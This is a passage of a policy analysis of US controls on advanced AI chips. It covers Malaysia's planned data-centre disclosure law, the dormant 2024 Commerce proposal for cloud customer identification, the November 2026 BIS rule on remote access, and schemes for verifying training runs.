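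Legislators may have preferred location checks because the chip maker would do most of the work, whereas a registry would require BIS to hire staff and maintain records for years. Both proposals also address the same worry, so a politician who backed location checks could feel that the problem was being dealt with.

Washington also tried to get other governments to do some of the tracking. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). CNAS had similarly proposed in 2023 that countries including Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand run their own checks on chip users, with training from BIS. But Malaysia could not track the shipments properly without knowing who the customers were.

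### Monthly reports to BIS

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them to BIS every month. According to Katten, each report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction.

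Together with other buyers' licence applications, the reports should give BIS a much better picture of new shipments to the five countries. But they record only sales, and the exemption does not require recipients to tell BIS if they later move or resell a chip. The reports also concern the American companies that BIS trusts most. They could still serve as the first entries in a registry if BIS later required companies to report resales. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could supply some information about chips after they are sold, but only for customers who share it.

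### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government would legislate to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processors they import (Malaysiakini, *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口*, 2026). The government also wanted to know each data centre's location, its operator and the large cloud companies behind it. Of 117 approved projects, 55 had started operating, and Johari said that supervision would continue after approval.

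He gave smuggling as one reason, saying that some people had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then sent them abroad. Six days later, however, he told journalists in Shenzhen that he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Officials would look for evidence in customs declarations and shipping manifests, but both depend on exporters declaring what they send, which smugglers have strong reasons not to do. Malaysia also requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, under a 2010 law on strategic goods, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

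A disclosure law would record the chips that arrived, so officials could ask a data centre why it had 2,000 fewer than it had imported. Its value depends on details the government had not settled. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, inspectors could count chips but could not select specific ones at random, and an owner might show them the same chips at two sites.

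Electricity use is a poor substitute for a count of chips. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts and its newer B200 at 1,000 watts, so ten megawatts could supply about 14,300 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The chips may not draw their rated power, and other processors, memory, networking and cooling also use electricity. Tom's Hardware noted that chips may also sit in storage for some time after they arrive.

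Power data could still expose an owner who claims to have thousands of working chips in a data centre that uses almost no electricity. Low power use would have been a useful clue in the Super Micro case if, as prosecutors allege, a site contained non-working replicas. An owner could raise the site's power use by running other machines, but this would cost money and might look odd to an inspector.

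By 24 November, the planned duty to declare chips had become narrower. Johari told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that it would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The article also reported that the Digital Ministry expected to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, subject to government approval. The narrower scope is reasonable for catching smugglers, since the other chips need no American licence, but it would give Malaysia a less complete picture of its computing power.

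Secrecy was also an obstacle. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that operators had not previously had to disclose their customers and that confidentiality agreements covered most of those relationships. Companies that provide only the building and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Tan said the immediate priority should be a secure, confidential reporting system.

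On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he had asked Washington for a list of the importing companies so that Malaysia could create records in a "public registry" and watch for later shipments. It is unclear what else the registry would hold or how public it would be. Publishing the quantities each company held would create the secrecy problem BIS had tried to avoid in 2024.

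The United States could presumably supply much of such a list, at least for new shipments, from its licence applications and monthly reports. Malaysia could then check the names against its customs records and, once it has a law, against what data centres declare. This would also require Malaysia to keep cooperating with American controls. On the day of Johari's request, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament that Malaysia would not accept conditions preventing China from investing and producing chips there, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*.

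## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out chips, so a foreign laboratory can train a model on them without any chip crossing a border. A chip registry would list the provider as the owner, and a location check would find the chips where they should be, so neither would reveal that the laboratory was using them.

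US export controls restricted shipping an advanced chip to China but not renting the same chip to a Chinese customer, which *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) described as a gap. American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring them to do so, but by early December 2026 it had not issued a final rule.

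### Identity checks borrowed from banking

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned Chinese customers from using controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim opposed a general ban because American cloud companies would lose business while Chinese developers built their own chips or rented elsewhere. They also thought renting was easier to control than exporting, since a provider can cut off a renter at any time but a government cannot recall an exported chip.

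They proposed a know-your-customer rule modelled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering. It would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4.
2. The provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and converts them into operations.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, checks the details against government registries and asks what the computing is for.
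4. The provider keeps records and reports customers who fit a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

An H100 at its theoretical peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 28 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would be about 14 million and 22 million chip-hours.

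Chip-hours overstate the size of the final training run, because developers also use rented chips for experiments. Egan and Heim estimated total use at perhaps two to four times the final run, so a customer could exceed the threshold even if its final run was well below it. They expected few such cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or at least as much.

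The provider would not need to see a customer's code or data, but without them it is hard to confirm what the customer is doing, since training a model and serving it to users can both take many chips. Some providers sell confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see either the code or the data. Egan and Heim thought the type of cluster and the way its chips were networked would give useful clues, and called for more research.

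A developer could avoid being reported by dividing a training run among providers. Some US bank customers did something similar when banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, splitting their money across accounts or days. Egan and Heim wanted providers to compare records, possibly with cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common. Antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so Egan and Heim asked the government for guidance.

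Heim and other researchers extended the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which treats cloud providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Providers would verify customers' identities, secure their infrastructure and keep records. They would also classify workloads, estimating whether a job is training or something else, and measure the compute each job used. Any rule requiring reports on large training runs would need this classification and measurement, because a customer's name does not show what the customer is computing.

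### Two executive orders, one proposal

The Commerce proposal originated in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. The order told Commerce to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud services, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021), Trump's national security adviser said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole". President Biden kept the order, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*.

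Under Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, cloud providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services checked their customers' identities. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024.

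The result differed considerably from Egan and Heim's scheme:

| | Egan and Heim | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to identify | Anyone near or above a compute threshold | Every foreign customer, however small |
| Services covered | Large-scale AI computing | Almost any rented computing, including free trials |
| Customers to report | Those with a high-risk profile | Foreign customers training certain large models |
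| Main concern | Highly capable AI and gaps in export controls | Foreign hackers, with AI added later |

Egan and Heim had suggested using the 2021 order for light checks on all customers and adding thorough checks above a threshold. Commerce proposed the light checks but did not require closer scrutiny of the largest customers' identities.

### Who had to check whom

The proposal applied to any US person offering "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It covered companies in the United States that resold other firms' services, as well as businesses with little connection to AI, such as content delivery networks. It excluded companies that only registered internet domain names.

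The proposal counted a US company's foreign branch as a provider, but not a subsidiary incorporated abroad. Whether the duties applied directly to a data centre in Malaysia could therefore depend on whether a branch or a subsidiary ran it. A subsidiary that resold its parent's services might still have come under the rules for foreign resellers.

Each provider would have written a customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. It would first have had to establish whether the customer and its beneficial owners were all US persons. A beneficial owner was defined as an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. If they were all US persons, the rest of the rules would not have applied.

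The proposal required providers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Before opening an account, the provider had to verify the customer's identity, using documents or other methods, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it was true. The provider's programme had to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

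Anyone located in the United States would have counted as a US person, so a foreign laboratory could have tried to avoid the checks by having someone in California open an account and pose as its only owner. Providers would have had to use reasonable diligence to detect this, but this would have been difficult without the customer's cooperation.

Each year, providers would have certified their programmes to Commerce, stating how many customers they had and how they checked them. They would have kept the customers' names in their own files, for law enforcement to request, rather than sending Commerce a list. This would have limited the loss of privacy, but the government would usually have needed a suspicion before it looked at the names.

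If Commerce found that a foreign person, or many people in a foreign country, were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, it could restrict or ban their accounts. Each restriction would lapse after a year unless Commerce extended it.

Providers could also ask for an exemption from identity checks. To get one, a provider would need an approved programme for detecting and preventing abuse, and Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared threat data with other firms. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

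### Reports on large training runs

A provider would have had to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of helping with cyber attacks, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The rule would also have covered indirect arrangements. For example, an American company that invested in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits would have had to report the investment if it had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

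The report would have identified the customer and estimated the number of operations in the run, its start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also have described how the trained model's parameters would be protected and listed certain security incidents from the previous four years. Commerce estimated that a report would take about 20 minutes on average, which looks optimistic because the provider would have had to get much of this information from the customer.

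Commerce would have required providers to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs, but it did not specify a method. A provider that sold confidential computing might know little more than the size of an order.

Foreign resellers had the same duty but reported to their American supplier, which had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The supplier could work only with resellers that had an adequate identification programme. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

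### One training run, three providers

The Commerce Department never set the technical threshold for a report, but suppose it had chosen 10^26 operations. A laboratory in Jakarta plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and rents the computing power through a reseller in Singapore, which divides the work equally among three American cloud providers. Each provider would supply 4 × 10^25 operations, or about 11 million chip-hours, which is well below the threshold even though the whole run exceeds it.

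An honest reseller would have caught this, because it would have had to verify the laboratory's identity and could see all three orders. The duty to report depended on the model being trained, so it did not matter that each provider's share was too small on its own. The reseller would have reported the run to its suppliers, and Commerce might have received three reports.

If the laboratory used three resellers, one for each provider, nobody in the supply chain might have seen the whole run. The proposal defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a reseller with good reason to suspect a larger project would still have had to report it. But a laboratory that told each reseller it was training a smaller model would probably have escaped, because nobody had a duty to compare the three sets of records containing its name. The proposal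 encouraged firms to share data about cyber abuse but did not ask them to add up a customer's computing.

One of the three providers might instead be a Malaysian company with its own data centre. The proposal would not have applied to it, even if all its chips came from Nvidia, because it would not have been a US person, a reseller of American cloud services or a business operating in the United States. The two American providers would have had records of only two-thirds of the run.

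Splitting a run also has a technical drawback, because training needs fast links between chips, though this should matter less as distributed training improves. Egan and Heim treated splitting as a real risk but noted that an order for thousands of chips usually involves negotiating with a sales team, so each provider would probably know it had a large customer.

Even a complete and timely report would not have stopped the training run. The proposal did not require a licence for training, and Commerce could have restricted accounts only for malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had at least 180 days to apply a restriction, while 20,000 H100s could in theory complete 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

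A Chinese laboratory that gave its real name could also have kept renting computing power lawfully. Egan and Heim had wanted to pair identity checks with a licence requirement for selling above-threshold computing to organisations on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Commerce's proposal included only identity checks and reporting, so it would have helped officials see these rentals but left the gap in export controls open.

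### Cost, privacy and foreign customers

Commerce had consulted on the identity checks in September 2021, before the AI provisions existed. It received 21 comments, which it summarised without naming the commenters. The comment period on the full proposal ran until 29 April 2024.

Many of the 2021 commenters supported identity checks and record-keeping, but most expected new requirements to be a burden, and some thought skilled hackers would evade any check. Providers normally asked for an email address and a method of payment, but differed in what else they collected. Commenters wanted the freedom to adjust checks to the risk, and Commerce granted it. Commerce also let American resellers use their supplier's programme, and dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because it considered this unduly burdensome.

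Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low estimate is based on 25 affected providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The high estimate works out to about $93,000 a firm.

The estimate for large providers may nonetheless be too low. Commerce assumed that each firm would have to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, at about $39 each, but it also noted that four large companies dominate the market. If one of them had to check a million new accounts a year, it would pay $39 million at that rate. The total also leaves out foreign resellers' compliance costs and any sales that American providers lost.

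In 2021, too, some commenters warned that the threat of account restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers based elsewhere. Commerce replied that it would consider the competitive effect before imposing a restriction, but this did not address customers who might leave simply to avoid being identified. Egan and Heim also recognised the risk of losing customers and recommended agreeing similar rules with allies. Their threshold would have exempted small customers, whereas Commerce's proposal applied even to someone renting a single server.

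Commenters asked Commerce to make the rules consistent with the data-protection laws of the European Union and California. Commerce said it had tried to do so, reasoning that the information was either not protected by those laws or covered by an exemption. The proposal would have required providers to limit access to the records, but foreign customers would still have had to trust an American company with their details, knowing that US investigators could request them.

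Others worried about duplication and urged Commerce to build on existing procedures for sanctions and technology supply chains. Commerce drew on the sanctions procedures when it designed the account restrictions, and concluded that the proposal did not duplicate any federal rule.

The definition of a covered AI model was probably the weakest part of the draft. It included any model that could help with cyber attacks, including by finding software flaws or spreading disinformation, and that met conditions Commerce would publish later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that this could capture transactions involving all sufficiently large models. Commerce reasonably wanted to be able to update the conditions as the technology changed, but providers had to comment on a reporting duty without knowing which training runs would trigger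 it.

### What survived January 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which had called for the reports on AI training and the duties of foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984 of 2021, the basis for the identity checks and account restrictions. The proposed regulation's list of legal authorities cites the 2021 order but not the 2023 one.

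Executive Order 13984 relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* sets out. The act lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, in this case one over foreign cyber attacks that began on 1 April 2015. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president renews it. On 27 March 2025, a few days before the anniversary, a presidential document in the White House's *Administration of Donald J. Trump, 2025* (2025) described the emergency and listed Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken to address it. Being listed does not prove that an order is still in force, because the document also listed part of Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked. But there is no sign that Trump has revoked Executive Order 13984, which he issued himself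 in 2021.

In early December 2026, the proposal was best described as dormant. Commerce had not issued a final rule and, as far as is known, had not formally withdrawn the draft. The 2021 order told Commerce to *propose* regulations, so officials could argue that publishing the draft had satisfied it.

Commerce could probably still finalize the identity-check requirement under the 2021 order. It might also be able to cover some resellers' customers, because the order mentions people who sublet cloud services as well as those who rent them directly. The requirement to report AI training would be harder to defend without a new order or law.

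The loss of Executive Order 14110 therefore explains only part of the delay. Commerce took three years to turn the 2021 order into a proposal, and by December 2026, almost three years later, it had not issued a final rule. Two administrations had the authority to require identity checks during that time.

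## The 2026 rule on renting chips remotely

Since 19 November 2026, a foreign data centre that rents more than a small cluster of advanced American chips to Chinese companies has needed a US export licence. BIS imposed this requirement through export controls because the 2024 cloud proposal is still dormant. The change narrowed a position BIS had held for nearly eighteen years.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

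In January 2009, BIS advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A customer who rents a chip sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is.

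Remote renting became much more important once Chinese companies could no longer legally buy the best AI chips. In October 2023, BIS required a licence for chips exported to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly state whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smuggling probably explains some of that growth, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could rent legally nearby.

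Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the bill was still not law when BIS acted in November, and senators were also seeking tougher limits on China's access to American chips.

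Also in January 2026, BIS published its final rule easing licence reviews for certain chips bound for China, and the government attached customer checks to sales of Nvidia's H200. Chinese buyers can rent out their H200s, so checking only the buyers would have left the chips' later users unchecked. But the checks applied only to chips sold to China, and most of the rented computing that worried Congress was in other countries.

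### What needs a licence

BIS will accept comments on its new interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50), until 19 January 2027.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A covered company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. As in the 2024 proposal, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it.

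The licence requirement depends on how much computing power covered companies can use, not on the data centre's total size. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 500 to a Chinese company without a licence, but one with 1,000 would need a licence to rent out 800. WilmerHale's account suggests that BIS adds together the access of all covered companies, in which case eight Chinese start-ups renting 100 chips each would also cross the threshold.

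BIS counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it just by spreading customers over several buildings. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the links are only digital. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

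The rule also covers some indirect access. If a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the rule may require a licence. According to Holland & Knight, this requirement extends to customers that merely provide AI models to a covered company. This category is broad because an AI developer with no Chinese owners may still have Chinese clients.

A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers years after buying its chips needs permission too. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn buyers about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

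The rule makes no exception for American companies' data centres abroad. If Microsoft rented 800 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, it would face the same requirement as a Malaysian operator. Microsoft could rent the same chips to that company in Virginia without a licence. National Law Review's analysis explains that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and that the rule refers throughout to foreign data centres. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also reads the rule this way, though it expected BIS to clarify the point.

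### What 12 million TPP can train

Converting the threshold into the FLOP of a training run takes three steps:

1. Divide 12 million by 16, for 16-bit numbers. This gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 15,832 TPP each, 758 H100s would just exceed it.
2. Allow for the gap between theoretical and actual speed. If the chips average 40% of their peak, they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
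3. Multiply by the length of the run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations is about 43 times larger than what a cluster at the threshold could complete in 90 days. Finishing it in that time would take about 32,000 H100s, and a cluster at the threshold would need more than ten years.

BIS has therefore set the licence requirement far below the scale of the largest training runs. A cluster at the threshold would take less than four days to perform 10^23 operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained mainly on biological data. It could also serve a finished model to many users, so the rule will affect Chinese companies that don't intend to train large models.

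The low threshold makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting a training run across data centres. A Chinese laboratory that wanted 32,000 H100s without any provider needing a licence would have to rent from at least 43 unlinked data centres. Training across so many sites would be slow, and BIS might argue that the laboratory had linked them by running one job on all of them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent chips suitable for training the most advanced models equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Keeping all of those rentals below the threshold would take nearly 1,600 separate data centres.

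Unless BIS raises the threshold, ordinary business customers will also reach it with fewer chips as chips improve. It takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s to exceed 12 million TPP, but only 223 of the newer B300s.

### Checking the customer's customers

BIS expects a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and to be able to hand it over. Those checks must cover whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

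If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a red flag. It then presumes that the seller knows the chips are for a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

Suppose a server maker has an order from a data centre in Osaka whose largest tenant is a Singaporean company. Unlike most shipments to Malaysia, a shipment to Japan does not need a licence simply because of where it is going. The server maker asks who owns the tenant, but the operator says a confidentiality agreement prevents it from answering. Under an ordinary knowledge test, the server maker might have tried to argue that it did not know, but now it must get an answer that settles the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

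Making the seller question the operator is probably the most important feature of the rule. BIS has few inspectors abroad, but an operator that wants new chips has to satisfy the seller. The seller has less leverage over an operator that already has all the chips it needs. An operator can also lie, and a tenant can hide its real owners behind nominees. The seller would then have a complete file and no reason to suspect anything.

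The rule exempts data centres that give covered companies computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and software that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of software, so someone has to establish what the customer is computing, which the rule's ownership checks do not show.

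### Contracts already in place

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. BIS did not define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it is reasonable to expect anything above 12 million TPP to count.

The penalty for missing the deadline is unclear. Under the rule, the operator could face "future export restrictions", which might mean it could not buy more American chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* mentions fines, criminal charges or a place on a US trade blacklist. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so it is hard to say what offence an operator without one would commit.

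BIS also argued that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 controls had always covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had violated this requirement to disclose the violations voluntarily.

If a Malaysian data centre bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and rented 6,000 of them to a Chinese company, the original export may, in BIS's view, have been illegal. If it rented the company 3,000, the export would not have broken the old control on this ground, but continuing the service would now require a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and National Law Review's article mocks the idea that a prohibition could have existed for three years without the industry noticing. The companies have a reasonable complaint, since BIS had never withdrawn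 its published guidance that computing services were outside the rules.

### Compared with the 2024 proposal

The 2026 rule brings back the idea that someone must check who is renting AI chips, but otherwise the two have little in common:

| | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to check | US cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services | Chip sellers and foreign data centres of any nationality |
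| Data centres in the United States | Covered | Not covered |
| Customers | All foreign customers, however small | Companies tied to China and other listed countries, with a licence needed above 12 million TPP |
| What the government receives | Reports on large foreign training runs and yearly certificates | Licence applications, reports on recommender systems and customer checks on request |
| Power to refuse | Only over malicious cyber activity | Yes, through the licence |
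| Main purpose | Tracing hackers and learning about AI training | Denying computing power to China |
| Status in early December 2026 | Never completed | In force since 19 November |

The new rule covers a Malaysian company with its own data centre because the company's chips fall under US export controls. The 2024 proposal would not have covered that company. Under the new rule, a laboratory in Jakarta with no Chinese owners or clients could train a model of any size without BIS learning about it through the rule, whereas in 2024 Commerce wanted a report.

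BIS has adopted a broader licence requirement than the one Egan and Heim proposed in 2023. It covers all companies based in the listed countries, not only organisations on the Entity List, and has a much lower threshold. But it doesn't include the general identity checks they wanted alongside it. The gap is most obvious in the United States, where the 2026 rule requires no checks on foreign customers, although the 2024 proposal would have required them.

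### Doubts about legal authority

Export law gives BIS power over goods, software and technology, and BIS had long accepted that computing services fall outside all three. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that officials thought they needed a new statute, and thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

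Some parts of the rule look legally safer than others. A government that licenses exports can ask what the buyer will do with the goods, and BIS already restricts many exports because of their intended use. A licence requirement for new chips bound for a data centre with large Chinese customers fits that pattern. It is harder to justify calling it a "transfer" when an operator leaves its chips in place and signs a contract with a different customer. The 90-day requirement may be the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it applies to services already under way and does not clearly rest on a particular prohibition.

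Congress could settle most of the legal questions about the rule by passing Lawler's bill, and Nvidia has supported legislation to give the rule a firmer basis. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime, a data-centre operator could challenge the rule in court, but a company that needs American chips may hesitate to sue the agency that licenses their export.

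### A rule written outside Commerce

BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but its announcement says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council. An agency does not usually distance itself from its own regulation in this way.

The wording followed a public quarrel. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Commerce on television for delaying action against Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Two days earlier, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) had cited sources who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled restrictions after Trump approved them three times. Lutnick reportedly warned that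 tighter ones could start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*.

Those reports mainly concern whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so they are only indirect evidence of Lutnick's view of the remote-access rule. The announcement is better evidence of a split. Trump added to the confusion on 16 November, a day after the release, when he told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would make a decision (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). The rule still took effect three days later.

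Commerce must now run and enforce a licensing system that other parts of the government wrote. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will judge each one individually, without published criteria. The text would allow it to refuse nearly all the Chinese customers or approve most of them.

### Early reactions

Most analysts thought the rule was a major step, provided that Commerce enforces it. ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November, and about a third of what China could use to train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated the overall share at 24% in October. The estimates are close, but both depend on assumptions about private contracts and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's April estimate, made before it changed its model, was more than a third.

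ChinaTalk estimated that the United States would gain about six months of additional lead. But it doubted that Commerce would be willing to act, because a week after the rule came out, Trump had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, was more optimistic. He told Mint that even "half-hearted enforcement" would make this "a pretty big shift".

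Cutting off legal rentals could also increase smuggling. Mint raised the possibility of a rush to move chips from Malaysia to China before the February deadline, although American companies might rent the freed capacity instead. US officials can at least ask about a chip that stays in a Malaysian data centre. The US government was sending more export-control officers to its embassies, which suggests it took the smuggling risk seriously.

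Much of industry's detailed early response came from law firms advising the affected companies. Holland & Knight described a significant new compliance burden along the whole supply chain. Morrison Foerster identified the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as points for companies to comment on. Nvidia promised to apply the rule worldwide, though the rule already applied worldwide.

Governments in the region had reasons to cooperate even if they disliked the rule. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower export-control status, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia, the largest hub for this business, asked Washington for clarification and requested the names of chip importers, but refused to accept limits on Chinese investment. Malaysia's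 own data-centre law is not due before Parliament until 2027, so when the 90 days end in February, BIS will probably have to rely largely on what operators and their suppliers tell it.

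## How a training run could be verified

The November 2026 rule requires chip sellers to find out who rents advanced chips in foreign data centres, but usually not what those customers are computing. Training-run verification would give a regulator or a rival government that information.

The developer has to convince an inspector that none of its chips took part in a forbidden training run, and it wants to do so without revealing its model's weights, training data or code. Because the inspector cannot directly observe that a run did not happen, the developer must in practice account for everything its chips did. If permitted work took up all their computing time, they could not have been used for a forbidden run.

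Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, split the task into four checks:

1. The declared work happened as the developer described it.
2. The declared models, data and code comply with the rules.
3. The developer's known data centres did no undeclared work.
4. The developer has no hidden data centres and no large collection of chips scattered elsewhere.

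Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s in a country that requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations. The developer reports that it trained four unrelated models in about ten weeks, using 3 × 10^25 operations for each. The inspector wants to know whether the four were really one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and whether the developer owns chips it has not reported.

Much of the research assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which cheats only if it can still appear to comply. A developer that refuses inspection outright is easier to deal with, because refusing is a sign of guilt.

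### Snapshots, transcripts and a trusted cluster

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that covers all four checks. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 operations.) It has six steps:

1. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short number that changes completely if the data changes at all.
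2. The chip stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run. This contains the data in the order of use, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at intervals. At first the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.
4. The inspector picks chips at random, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
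5. The developer loads the real transcript into a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster compares the transcript with the hashes, then re-runs a few segments of the training to see whether they lead to the recorded weights.
6. The cluster tests the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the operations, and reports whether the developer passed.

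The inspector learns nothing useful about the weights from a hash, but the developer cannot later find different weights that match it. The weights have to be hashed at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

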